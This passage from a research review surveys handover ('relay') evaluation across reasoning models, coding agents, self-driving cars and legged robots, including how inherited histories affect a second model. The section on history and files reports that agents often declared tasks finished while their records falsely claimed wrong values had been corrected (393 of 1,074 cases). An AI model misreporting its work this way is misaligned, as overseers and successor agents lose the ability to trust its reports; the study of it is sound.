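On 200 maths problems that all 15 models had solved in eight out of eight attempts, the models recovered 74.9% of the time on average. On coding problems the average was 59.1%. The table shows the maths results for five of the models.

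| Model | Average benchmark score | Recovery | Distraction at the start | Distraction at 80% | Recovery with opening paragraph kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 59.9% | 98.4% | 97.0% | 98.0% | 96.4% |
| LIMO-32B | 67.3% | 29.3% | 18.0% | 31.0% | 56.8% |
| R1-Qwen-32B | 72.3% | 69.8% | 21.0% | 88.5% | 84.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 81.0% | 71.8% | 32.5% | 82.5% | 83.5% |
| AM-Thinking-32B | 82.6% | 33.4% | 16.5% | 44.0% | 57.1% |

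As with the Humanoid agents, a high score on the ordinary test did not guarantee a good result here. AM-Thinking-32B had the highest benchmark score of the 15 models but the second-lowest recovery rate, while the much smaller Qwen3-1.7B almost always recovered.

Distractions did the most damage at the start of the reasoning. Models often begin by restating the question, and Li and Goyal suspected that this keeps the later reasoning on topic. When they kept the model's opening paragraph and put the distraction after it, 13 of the 15 models recovered at least 79% of the time. The prompt contained the question in both versions, so the models always had access to it.

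Unlike a relay, this test used distractions from the model's own reasoning on another problem, so they were in the model's own style and useless by design. Li and Goyal also tried distractions from five other models. The results hardly changed, with AM-Thinking-32B recovering 33.9% of the time instead of 33.4%. The smallest R1 model changed most, doing better with other models' text (68.8% compared with 60.6%). Irrelevant reasoning evidently harms these models whoever wrote it, so low recovery rates are weak evidence that models have particular trouble with other models' text.

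Li and Goyal trained small models to imitate the reasoning of three larger ones, using only solutions that reached the right answer. The models that imitated AM-Thinking-32B recovered less often than the others, although their benchmark scores were similar. Reinforcement learning then closed the gap in recovery. A likely reason, which they did not test, is that models make many mistakes during reinforcement learning and are rewarded for recovering from them, whereas the correct solutions they imitated contained few mistakes.

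### Building on a stronger model's reasoning

Li and Goyal also tested whether models could use good reasoning from a stronger model. For each model, they chose problems it had solved at most once in eight attempts, and gave it the first 20% to 80% of a correct solution by DeepSeek-R1, Qwen3-235B or QwQ-32B. They tested only the ten weaker models, because the other five had too few such problems.

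On maths problems that were too hard for all ten models, none succeeded more than 9.2% of the time. On each model's own set of unsolved problems, which are easier on the whole, the average success rate was 26.7%. This average overstates how well the models continued the reasoning, because 18.6% of the partial solutions already contained the correct answer. Models sometimes rejected a correct answer in the partial solution and gave a wrong one instead.

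When the same kind of guidance came with problems the models could already solve, all 15 succeeded at least 98% of the time, so the unfamiliar style was probably not the main obstacle. The low scores on harder problems seem to reflect the models' existing limits. For a language model, this test is one of the closest equivalents to a relay from good runs, and the models did far better on it than the Humanoid agents did on theirs.

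Later work found more benefit from partial reasoning. Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning that Travels*, split the reasoning of three stronger models into ten pieces and gave four weaker models one piece, then two, and so on. Without this help, the weaker models solved 16% to 46% of the problems on AIME, a maths competition. With the complete reasoning, they nearly matched the stronger models.

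In one version of the test, the weaker models had to answer immediately, and 94.5% of their first correct answers came after the solution had appeared in the text, so they were mostly copying it. In the other version they could keep reasoning, and 88.1% of their first correct answers came before the solution appeared. Cheng and colleagues apparently did not exclude problems the weaker models could solve alone, which would account for some of those early successes. Their results therefore don't contradict the low guidance scores, which came only from problems the models nearly always failed.

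*Reasoning Relay* (2025) reports that models continue another model's reasoning better when both belong to the same family. In one cross-family example, Gemma-3-1B took over a quarter of the way through Llama-3.1-70B's reasoning and reached 36.2% accuracy, compared with 60.8% when Llama completed the reasoning itself. But Gemma has about a seventieth as many parameters as Llama, so its lower ability could explain much of the drop.

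### Switching models in the middle of a conversation

Khraishi and colleagues used a design very similar to the agent-by-agent table in relay evaluation. They took nine models and tried every combination in which model A handles a conversation up to the last turn and model B writes the final reply. The effect of the switch is

Δ(A→B) = (B's score after A's turns) − (B's score after its own turns)

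The experiments used 200 conversations on each of two benchmarks. In CoQA, a model answers ten questions about a passage. In Multi-IF, a user adds new instructions over three turns, and the final reply has to follow all of them.

Switching models changed Multi-IF scores by anywhere from a loss of about 8 percentage points to a gain of 13. Of the 72 switches between different models, 18 had a statistically significant effect on Multi-IF and 16 on CoQA, while chance would produce about four on each. Many of these effects were improvements. A switch raised the score by about 2 points on average across the published Multi-IF table. GPT-5-nano, one of the smaller models, did much better after almost any other model's turns than after its own, probably because those turns gave it a good example to follow.

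To find out where the effects come from, Khraishi and colleagues fitted the model

Δ(A→B) = μ + α_A + β_B + ε_AB

This has the same form as the round-robin model of relay failure rates, with an average (μ), one term for each of the two models, and a remainder (ε_AB) for the pair. The first-model influence, α_A, measures how much better or worse than average other models do after A's turns. The second-model susceptibility, β_B, measures how much more or less than average B gains from taking over.

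The table applies the formula to two Multi-IF switches, using values calculated from the published effects. All figures are in percentage points.

| Switch | Average | First-model influence | Second-model susceptibility | Predicted | Observed | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to GPT-5-nano | 2.0 | 1.5 | 7.7 | 11.2 | 13.1 | 1.9 |
| GPT-5-nano to Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2.0 | −2.6 | −4.0 | −4.6 | −7.6 | −3.0 |

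Most of the first gain comes from GPT-5-nano's own tendency to benefit. The second loss is larger than expected from either model's average, so this pair seems to work together unusually badly. However, with 200 conversations, the remaining 3 points could easily be due to chance.

The formula explained 70% of the variation in effects on CoQA and 74% on Multi-IF, so a company could estimate most switching effects from two numbers per model without testing every pair. But some of this fit may be an artefact. Every effect in B's column subtracts the same baseline, so if B scored low by chance in its 200 solo conversations, all eight switches to B will look better than they should. In the formula, this error would appear as susceptibility. This may partly explain why models' susceptibility correlated only weakly between the two benchmarks (about 0.2), while first-model influence was more consistent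 (about 0.6).

### Taking over interrupted coding tasks

In *Handoff Debt*, KC and Budathoki (2026) interrupted coding agents working on tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark that uses automatic tests to check repairs to real software faults. They stopped the first agent after its first edit, after its first test result, and after its first edit following a failed test. This gave 181 states, drawn from 75 tasks, from which another agent could take over.

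From each state, a second agent continued with the same files. It received either the files alone or the files plus the full log of the earlier work, a free-form summary of it, or notes on it under fixed headings. In the main experiment, the first agent was always Qwen3.6-27B, and the second was one of three models.

| Second agent | Solved, files only | Solved, files and full log | Median actions and results, files only | Median actions and results, full log |
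|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 46.4% | 52.5% | 99 | 41 |
| Gemma | 42.5% | 49.2% | 49 | 21 |
| Devstral | 34.3% | 49.2% | 175 | 73 |

The log more than halved the second agent's work, because that agent no longer had to find out what the first had changed and tested. The log had a smaller effect on the success rate, which rose by 6 to 15 percentage points. Summaries and structured notes also saved work, but only Devstral solved significantly more tasks with them.

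These averages combine very different takeover states. In 61 of the 181, the first agent had already fixed the fault, so the second agent would have succeeded by doing nothing. Devstral still spoiled 14 of these 61 solutions when given the files alone, and three when given the full log. In the 110 states where the work was unfinished and nothing else was broken, success was much rarer, at 14% to 24% with the files alone and 24% to 27% with the log.

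KC and Budathoki did not run the second agents from the untouched files, so we can't tell from their results whether inheriting the first agent's edits was better than starting again.

### Stronger and weaker models taking over

Ganz and colleagues made that comparison in 58,000 runs on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. They paired Claude Haiku 4.5 with the stronger Claude Opus 4.7, and GPT-5.6 Luna with the stronger GPT-5.6 Sol, and tested handovers in both directions within each pair.

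They switched models at seven points, based on how long the first model usually took. The second model always inherited the edited files, together with one of four kinds of history:

- the full history, in the form of the second model's own earlier turns
- a summary by the first model
- a summary by the second model
- no history, only a short message that another agent had worked on the task.

The table gives the percentage of tasks solved, averaged over the seven switching points. The scores for each model alone differ between columns because they cover only the tasks still running at the switch.

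| | GPT-5.6, weaker to stronger | Claude, weaker to stronger | GPT-5.6, stronger to weaker | Claude, stronger to weaker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker model alone | 58.7 | 60.7 | 63.6 | 54.6 |
| Stronger model alone | 83.7 | 79.2 | 85.8 | 75.8 |
| Full history | 67.5 | 69.2 | 81.0 | 65.6 |
| First model's summary | 68.8 | 71.8 | 79.8 | 66.8 |
| Second model's summary | 68.8 | 69.6 | 80.4 | 63.7 |
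| Files only | 79.7 | 72.4 | 75.4 | 60.9 |

When the stronger GPT-5.6 model took over with the full history, it solved 67.5% of the tasks, compared with 83.7% by itself. Removing the history and keeping the files raised its success rate to 79.7%. The same change raised the stronger Claude model's success rate by about 3 points. When the weaker model took over, removing the history lowered the success rate by about 5 points in both families. The 95% confidence intervals exclude zero for all four differences, but Ganz and colleagues ran each task only once in each condition.

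For Claude, switching from the weaker model to Opus with the full history cost $1.61 per task on average, largely because Opus had to process the long history at every step. Abandoning the weaker model's work at the same point and starting again with Opus would have cost $0.90 and solved more tasks.

### Separating the files from the history

When a stronger model takes over from a weaker one and fails, the weaker model may have left the files in a bad condition, or its history may have misled the stronger model about what to do next. Removing the history should make little difference if the files are the problem, but if the history is the problem, the stronger model should do almost as well with the files alone as it does from a fresh start.

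The next table applies this to the results above. It begins with the second model working alone, then adds the inherited files, then the history.

| Switch | Second model alone | Change from inheriting the files | Further change from the full history | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6, weaker to stronger | 83.7% | −4.0 | −12.2 | 67.5% |
| Claude, weaker to stronger | 79.2% | −6.8 | −3.2 | 69.2% |
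| GPT-5.6, stronger to weaker | 63.6% | +11.8 | +5.6 | 81.0% |
| Claude, stronger to weaker | 54.6% | +6.3 | +4.7 | 65.6% |

About three quarters of GPT-5.6's loss came from the weaker model's history, while about two thirds of Claude's came from the weaker model's files. Ganz and colleagues emphasise what the two families have in common, but this difference affects how users can avoid the loss. A GPT-5.6 user could avoid most of it by deleting the history, while a Claude user would do better to also restore the original files.

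The problem for GPT-5.6 seems to have been something in the weaker model's account of the work. The length of the history is unlikely to be the cause, because the summaries were short and the stronger model did almost as badly with them as with the full history.

Subtracting the weaker model's steps, we estimate that the stronger GPT-5.6 model took about 7 steps after receiving the full history, 15 after receiving only the files and 17 when it worked alone. With the history, it may have accepted the weaker model's diagnosis and finished too soon. Claude Opus took about 27 steps with or without the history, and the history hurt its performance less.

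The stronger models may have relied on the history because they were not told that another model had written it. Ganz and colleagues tested this by adding a message telling Claude that a different model had done the earlier work. The success rate rose only from 69.3% to 70.5%, so not being told about the switch explains little of the loss. The researchers did not try the message with GPT-5.6, where the history mattered more.

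*AgentBaton* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared giving the second model the history as part of the conversation with giving it a log file that it could search. On DeepSWE, a benchmark of long programming tasks, the weaker model Qwen3.8-27B first did the equivalent of three quarters of its usual run. GPT-5.6 Sol then solved 58.4% of the tasks with the history in the conversation and 67.3% with the log file, close to the 68.1% it solved alone. Two other strong models, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, also did better with the log file, but worse than they did alone.

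When Qwen took over from a stronger model, it usually did better with the history in the conversation if that model was GLM or Kimi. After GPT-5.6 Sol, the log file worked better in three of four comparisons. Li and colleagues suggest that this is because GPT-5.6 Sol's full reasoning is hidden, so part of its history is missing whatever the format.

They also found that switching to a weaker model can beat both models working alone. Claude Opus 5 solved 67.3% of the DeepSWE tasks and GPT-5.6 Luna solved 60.2%, but when Opus began and Luna finished, they solved 76.1%. The gain over Opus is about ten of the 113 tasks, so it could be partly luck, but four of the five stronger models improved in this way when Luna took over.

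A weaker model's history isn't always harmful. Ganz and colleagues also tested full-history switches on BrowseComp, a set of questions that require long web searches, and the stronger GPT-5.6 model recovered 96% of the gap between the two models, compared with 36% on the coding tasks. A list of pages already visited may be useful whichever model compiled it, while a wrong theory about a software fault can mislead the next model.

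A model's ability to use inherited work also varies by task. *Benchmarking Task Takeover Across Agent Handoffs* (Li, Maeda and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 1,039 takeover tasks. The models best at finding relevant evidence in the earlier work were not the best at continuing it.

None of these coding studies reproduces the robot relay exactly, because none restricts its main results to runs that the first model would have gone on to complete. A closer version would keep only the states from which the first model usually succeeds and test a second model of similar ability from them. A large rise in failures would show that the second model has trouble continuing another model's good work. The existing results don't separate this problem from the effects of weak or mistaken work.

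### When the history and the files disagree

Removing the whole history takes away true and false information together. Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, changed one item at a time. In their first experiment, an agent had to fill in a grid, such as a weekly plan, and had entered a wrong value. They froze 319 such situations and had GPT-5.5 or Claude Sonnet 5 continue from each one. The wrong value stayed in the grid, and only the history varied:

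- With the original history, the second model got 50% of the next few values right.
- With an added note that contained no useful information, it got 51%.
- With an added note that pointed out the mistake and gave the correct value, it got 66%.
- With a false history, in which the first agent had entered the correct value, it got 44%.

The last two histories both contained the correct value, so including it wasn't enough. In the false history, the entry already appeared right, so nothing prompted the second model to correct it. The two histories also differed in other ways, such as whether the value came from a user or from the agent, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of whether the history was true.

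The second experiment used AppWorld, a simulation of everyday apps. After an agent changed a database, for example by sending an email, Pakhomov and colleagues either kept the change or undid it. Independently of that choice, they showed the next model a message that the action had succeeded or failed. The table gives the share of tasks completed.

| | Change missing from the database | Change present in the database |
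|---|---|---|
| Message reports failure | 45% | 38% |
| Message reports success | 28% | 49% |

The models did better with the accurate message in both cases. The same success message lowered the completion rate by 17 points when it was false and raised it by 11 when it was true. Six more models mostly showed the same pattern, which was statistically clear in six of the eight models overall.

This may explain the reversal in the coding results. A weaker model is more likely to record a success that didn't happen, and a stronger model that reads the record may not check it. A stronger model's history is more often accurate, so a weaker model loses useful information without it. Ganz and colleagues did not measure how accurate the histories were, so this explanation is untested.

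False histories of this kind also arise without researchers introducing them, though how often depends on the task. In the runs that supplied the grid situations, agents declared the task finished 1,074 times. In 393 of those cases, the grid still contained a wrong value that the agent's history recorded as correctly entered. In AppWorld, by contrast, all 72 database changes that the system reported as successful had happened.

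## How well the test predicts behaviour in deployment

SAC agents fell after 38% of takeovers from one another on Humanoid, but that figure does not show how often a real robot would fall. To use a relay score as a forecast of deployment, meaning the agent's actual use, a researcher has to accept four further premises:

1. In use, the agent will meet states off its usual paths.
2. Those states resemble the ones that stranger agents supply.
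3. The simulator responds to the agent's actions as the real world would.
4. The score weights each kind of state by how often it occurs in use and how much harm a failure there would do.

Most machines that work among people plausibly need to be tested from unfamiliar states. But the weight a test gives each state almost never matches how often that state occurs in deployment, unless somebody has collected data on it.

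### Agents that always start and finish the task

Witty and colleagues expected agents to meet new states in deployment because real applications have so many possible states. Their example is a self-driving car that trained on typical road surfaces and then reaches a newly paved road.

Shortcuts may do no harm when an agent works in a more closed setting. A program that plays every game from the first move to the last will never take over from anyone, and neither will a fenced-off factory arm that begins each cycle in the same pose. Suau and colleagues point out that a habit of ignoring part of the situation is optimal as long as the agent keeps to its own paths and the environment does not change.

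Ordinary evaluation is the better guide for such an agent, because a better relay score does not reliably mean fewer falls in uninterrupted runs, even within one simulator. On Humanoid, practice with sixteen pretrained agents made falls rarer after takeovers but more common in ordinary runs. On Hopper, Lan and colleagues found that Self-Trajectory Augmentation reduced both, with failures in ordinary runs dropping from 5.75% to 0.42%.

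Interruptions are hard to rule out. Someone can bump into a robot, a motor can briefly lose power, and a software update in the middle of a task can make the new version start from a state the old one reached. If bumps and power cuts are the main concern, testing those directly makes more sense than borrowing states from another agent.

### A car that takes over from a driver

Lan and colleagues motivate relay evaluation with the example of a self-driving car that has to take over from a human, or from another program that has been prioritising speed, fuel economy or comfort. They note that we can assume little about the car's state at that moment. Their tests covered much narrower circumstances. Each robot was alone and had accurate readings, and the test agent took full control of it between one step and the next, in the middle of a run that was going well.

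Most evidence about real handovers concerns the opposite direction, from car to driver. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (Wang and Zhou, 2026) covers 16,446 such takeovers by 364 drivers, in cars with assistance systems that control speed and steering while the driver supervises. About 60% of the takeovers came at a turn, a lane change or a stop for a traffic light or sign, so handovers often happen for ordinary reasons.

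Wang and Zhou then examined 6,206 takeovers during otherwise continuous driving. In 65.6% of the cases where the driver braked or steered, the driver began to act before the system switched off. The median time between the two was 0.08 seconds, but the danger often kept growing for longer. In 2,031 cases, the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead when the system switched off. In 78.5% of these, the time to collision (the distance to the vehicle ahead divided by the closing speed) fell lower in the five seconds after the system switched off than it had in the five seconds before.

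This does not necessarily mean that the drivers responded badly. If the car slows down at a rate b relative to the vehicle ahead, time to collision changes at the rate

−1 + s · b / c²

Suppose the gap s is 20 metres and the closing speed c is 5 metres per second, so the time to collision is four seconds. Relative braking of slightly more than c² / 2s, or 0.63 metres per second squared, avoids a crash if the driver sustains it. But time to collision starts to rise only when braking exceeds c² / s, or 1.25 metres per second squared. A driver who brakes at a rate between these two values is preventing the crash while time to collision, the usual measure of danger, is still falling.

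A relay in traffic would therefore have to run long enough to show the outcome. Wang and Zhou estimate that about a quarter of the closing conflicts remained unresolved after five seconds. Lan and colleagues' 500 steps last four simulated seconds on Walker2d, which is long enough for a robot to fall over but may be too short for a car to resolve a conflict.

Other road users and faulty readings cause difficulties that a lone simulated robot does not face. Wang and Zhou reviewed 749 safety-critical takeovers and found that another vehicle had suddenly cut in in 11% of them. In 13%, the vehicle ahead was visible on video but missing, late or inconsistent in the car's recorded signals, and they could not tell which part of the system was responsible. A relay that always gives the test agent correct readings will not include signal problems like these.

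Other agents can also make simulated traffic too easy. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) reports that agents that had learned to drive by practising with one another, without human data, relied too heavily on other vehicles to cooperate. If these agents supplied the takeover states and also drove the surrounding cars, the agent being tested could pass every time and still hit a human driver who did not give way.

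The delay in taking over is another difference between the test and deployment. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (2025), a systematic review, found that people took 2.72 seconds on average to take over from a car, with study averages ranging from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. A car can respond faster than a person, but it first has to detect that the driver has stopped driving.

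Euro NCAP, which rates the safety of new cars in Europe, awards points to cars that can take over from an unresponsive driver. Its *Safe Driving Driver Engagement Protocol* (2026) allows a car to classify a driver as unresponsive after the driver's eyes have been closed for six seconds. The car must start to intervene within five seconds of the start of a distinct warning. It then slows to a stop, or to below 10 km/h, while staying in its lane and keeping its distance from traffic ahead. If the warning begins at six seconds, the driver's eyes may have been closed for eleven seconds when the car intervenes. At 100 km/h, the car travels about 300 metres in that time. A good driver's successful runs would contain few states like the one from which the car must then take over.

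This is very close to Lan and colleagues' example, because control passes from a human to a car. But Euro NCAP's *Driver Monitoring Test Procedure* (2026) calls for only one spot check. A test driver closes their eyes for at least 13 seconds or looks down at their lap for at least 14, on a paved track with no rain and more than a kilometre of visibility. The driver is only pretending, so the car is probably travelling steadily in its lane. A driver who has really collapsed might be pressing the accelerator or leaning on the wheel. The aim is also different, because the car has to stop safely rather than finish the journey.

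*Beyond the Benchmark* (Zhu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) describes a test closer to a relay, in which a published driving model took control 1.2 seconds before each of 90 events in recorded human driving. The test used a simulation that generates new camera images as the car moves. The human's recorded path completed all 90 events, so the reference failure rate was zero. The model succeeded in 82.2% of them.

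The model failed in about 18% of situations that a human had handled, even though it had originally learned by imitating human drivers. Taking over from a human may explain only some of these failures, since the vehicle, its cameras and the city were also new to the model. After further training, in which the model had to deal with the effects of its own speed choices, its success rate rose to 95.2%.

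### What successful runs leave out

Taking states from successful runs excludes hopeless positions from the test, but also many of the pushes, faults and near-failures that matter in deployment.

Suppose a stranger agent walks a robot across a room 200 times, and people bump into the robot in 20 of those runs. The robot falls in 12 of the 20 and recovers in the other eight, but loses speed. If the researcher keeps the 100 runs with the highest returns, as Lan and colleagues did, the 12 falls drop out. The eight recoveries probably drop out too, because their returns were lower than those of the 180 undisturbed runs. None of the takeover states would then come from runs with a bump, although a tenth of the original runs included one. Lan and colleagues' simulator had no bumps, so their test could not have included such states whichever runs they kept.

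A recent test with robot arms has the same limit. *Teaching Vision-Language-Action Models to Stop Safely* (2026) gives control to a modified policy at two points in the original policy's successful runs. One is ten steps after the gripper first starts to close, and the other is halfway from there to the end of the task. The comparison between policies is fair because they all start from the same states, but the test doesn't show what a policy would do after a mistake that the original policy could not correct.

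*Improving While Deployed* (2026) built a simulated driving test from real logs in which people had taken over from a self-driving model. This test should include more difficult situations than one built from successful drives, but its failure rate would probably overstate how often the model fails in ordinary driving.

States where a supervisor intervened are not always close to failure. *RoG-DAgger* (2026) studied when an expert controller should take over from a driving model during training. Its analysis suggests that some common rules trigger the takeover before it is necessary. The paper's hypothesis is that frequent early takeovers keep the model from reaching the dangerous states where expert help would be most useful. A test built from a very cautious supervisor's interventions could also lack such states.

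It would be better to sample states from successful runs, interventions and failed runs, and report a separate failure rate for each. The researcher would still need to check that another controller could succeed from the states in the last two groups.

### Pushed and fallen robots

Tests of real legged robots often create difficult states directly. In *Unified Humanoid Fall-Safety Policy from a Few Demonstrations* (2025), researchers cut the motor torque of a Unitree G1 humanoid for half a second to imitate a power failure, and the robot regained its balance. When they applied sudden forces that made a fall unavoidable, the robot softened the fall and got up. They also compared fall-recovery methods, with ten trials per method on each terrain.

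Other tests begin with the robot on the ground. *Learning Getting-Up Policies for Real-World Humanoid Robots* (2025) trained a G1 to get up from its back and its front on six kinds of terrain. The manufacturer's controller succeeded only when the robot lay on its back on a flat surface. *HiFAR* (2025) added falls onto the side and tested its method on another humanoid, the Booster T1. *Unified Perceptive Fall Safety for Humanoids* (Azulay, Xu and colleagues, 2026) combined fall avoidance, softer landings and standing up in one controller that uses a depth camera to adapt to the terrain.

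*ROOF* (Lu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) made the starting positions harder by placing a fallen G1 robot under tables, equipment cases and other obstacles, so that it had to make room for itself before it could stand. The robot recovered in 95 of 150 attempts (63%) across seven real scenes, which included furniture and arrangements of objects absent from its training.

These tests don't depend on a simulator being realistic, and they include many of the states that successful runs leave out. But they cover far fewer cases than the robot relay, where each test agent could face 19,500 takeovers. Lu and colleagues made 150 attempts. The researchers also choose the pushes, poses and obstacles, so their tests may miss an awkward position that another controller would reach naturally.

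A relay and a fall-recovery test measure different abilities. A failed relay usually ends when the robot falls, which is about where a fall-recovery test starts. In deployment, a robot that often falls but quickly gets up may be more useful than one that rarely falls but needs a person to lift it when it does. But if the robot is carrying something heavy near people, the fall itself may be the main danger.

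Push tests also can't fully replace relays, because a pushed robot usually starts from its own gait. A robot that will face both pushes and relays needs both tests.

### When the simulator is wrong

A simulated failure may come from the simulator instead of the agent. *Cam2Sim* (2026), a small, preliminary study, ran the same driving system three times each in the real world, in a standard simulator and in a version with more realistic images. The system failed every run in the standard simulator and completed every run with the realistic images.

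The test can also overestimate how well a robot will cope. A simulated floor may have more grip than a real one, or simulated motors may respond faster, so a robot could survive takeovers in simulation that would make it fall in reality. Relays are particularly prone to this error because they put the robot in unusual positions, and engineers may have adjusted the simulator to match the robot's normal walking without checking it in those positions.

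Comparisons between agents may be more reliable than the failure rates themselves. If unrealistically high grip makes every takeover easier, all the rates will be too low, but the best agent may still rank first. The ranking would not be reliable if one agent had learned to exploit the extra grip.

### How often failures happen and how much harm they do

Even a perfect simulator would not turn a relay score into a measure of risk. The expected harm in a period of use is

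H = Σₖ nₖ · fₖ · hₖ

where nₖ is the number of handovers of kind k, fₖ is the agent's failure rate in them, and hₖ is the average harm from each failure. A relay estimates fₖ for the kinds of state it includes, but says nothing about nₖ or hₖ.

The next table gives an invented example for two self-driving systems over 1,000 handovers. Harm is in arbitrary units.

| Kind of handover | Number | Harm per failure | System A fails | System B fails |
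|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 950 | 1 | 2% | 6% |
| Emergency | 50 | 100 | 40% | 10% |

If the relay sampled the two kinds in these proportions, A would fail 3.9% of the time and B 6.2%, so A would look safer even though its expected harm is 2,019 units and B's is 557. If the relay took its states only from successful routine driving, A's apparent advantage would be larger, with A failing 2% of the time and B 6%.

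Real logs could supply the missing numbers if they record all the driving, not only the handovers. Wang and Zhou note that they cannot calculate the probability of a takeover from their clips, which show only handovers. Researchers would also have to judge how much harm each failure causes. A robot falling onto a mat and a car hitting a pedestrian usually each count as one failure, but they should not carry the same weight.

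### What a failure or a pass establishes

One failure, even a rare or atypical one, is enough to disprove the claim that an agent can handle every controllable state. For the failure to count, the state must be controllable and the program must have transferred it correctly. To conclude that the weakness also exists outside the simulator, the researcher needs evidence that the simulated response is realistic.

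An engineer can act on such a result without knowing how often the state occurs. They may be able to train the agent on similar states, or delay a handover until the first controller has brought the machine into a position the second can manage. But deciding whether that work is worthwhile requires an estimate of how often the state occurs and how much harm would result.

An agent that passes the test may still fail when it takes over from agents it wasn't tested with. The number of stranger agents in the test matters more than the number of takeovers. Suppose a test agent survives 500 takeovers from each of ten strangers. If it would fail after taking over from a share p of all similar strangers, the chance that ten random draws include none of them is (1 − p)¹⁰, which is still 5% when p is 26%. The perfect score is therefore compatible with failure on about one new stranger in four.

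Even that limit applies only to strangers of the same kind. On Humanoid, SAC agents failed about five times as often from states reached by SA-PPO strangers as from states reached by SAC strangers trained with random settings. Testing with only the SAC strangers would therefore have greatly underestimated how often the agents failed with the SA-PPO strangers.

No finite number of passes can guarantee success from every controllable state, because a robot's positions and speeds vary continuously and the test samples only some of them. A guarantee would need a proof about how the controller and the body behave between the sampled states, and Lan and colleagues leave open how to certify an agent for all these states. For most purposes, engineers need only a low enough risk in the states that are likely to occur. A relay can help them judge that risk if its strangers resemble the controllers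 the agent will replace.

### The missing validation study

As of December 2026, no known study compares agents' takeover scores with their real-world performance, though one may exist. Studies of other tests show how such a comparison could be done and how it could go wrong.

*Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* (2026) compares six versions of a driving model in simulation and in real vehicles. For hazardous lane changes and late braking, the versions ranked in the same order in both settings. The correlations were −0.88 and −0.84, presumably negative because a higher score was better on one measure and worse on the other. This is encouraging, but with only six versions, a standard 95% interval for the strength of the first correlation runs from about 0.24 to 0.99.

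*ChairNav* (2026) measured real-world performance more directly. A self-driving wheelchair followed a 1.61-kilometre pavement route before and after training on data from user takeovers. In the recorded trials, the distance between takeovers rose from 29.2 to 57.4 metres, or from roughly 55 takeovers over the route to 28. But the study compared only two policies on this route. Two points always fit a straight line, so the results cannot show how well a test score predicts real-world performance.

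Researchers more often compare one artificial test with another than with behaviour in deployment. *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (2025) found a strong correlation between a full simulator and a driving test that requires less computation, but that analysis didn't compare either with driving on real roads. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) compared two kinds of benchmark across eight driving methods. An open-loop benchmark scores the path a system plans, while a closed-loop benchmark lets the system drive and respond to the results of its actions. The overall scores had a rank correlation of 0.90, although some methods ranked differently on the two benchmarks. The open-loop score for avoiding collisions had a correlation of only 0.45 with overall closed-loop performance.

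An open-loop score can even improve while the driving gets worse. When Zhu and colleagues gave their driving model conventional further training, its open-loop score rose from 0.698 to 0.809, but in closed-loop driving its success rate fell from 82.2% to 78.1% and collisions rose from 4.4% to 12.2%. The open-loop score measured the whole planned path, but the car followed only the first part of each plan before making a new one, so small errors in speed built up. Relay evaluation avoids this mistake because the test agent's actions affect the states it faces next. It could still fail to predict real performance for the other reasons described above.

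A proper validation study could use a small legged robot that can fall without much damage:

1. Train about 30 controllers for the same robot, with several methods, so that their relay scores cover a wide range. Train a separate group of stranger agents.
2. Before any real trials, record each controller's results in ordinary evaluation, a simulated push test and a relay. Publish the planned analysis at this point.
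3. On the real robot, let a stranger agent start walking and switch to the test controller at a random moment. Repeat this about 50 times per controller, with a harness to limit damage.
4. Run each controller by itself for many hours in the place where people will use it, and record every fall, its cause and any harm.
5. Check how well the relay scores predict the real results, and whether they improve on predictions from the other two tests.

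Fifty handovers for each of 30 controllers would total 1,500, ten times the number of attempts in Lu and colleagues' study. With 30 controllers, an observed correlation of 0.6 would have a 95% interval of about 0.31 to 0.79, which is wide but excludes zero.

The last two steps matter because a relay score might predict the outcomes of live handovers well without improving forecasts of falls in ordinary use. Engineers would then have little reason to run the test on controllers that always work alone, though it would still be useful for those that will take over from others.
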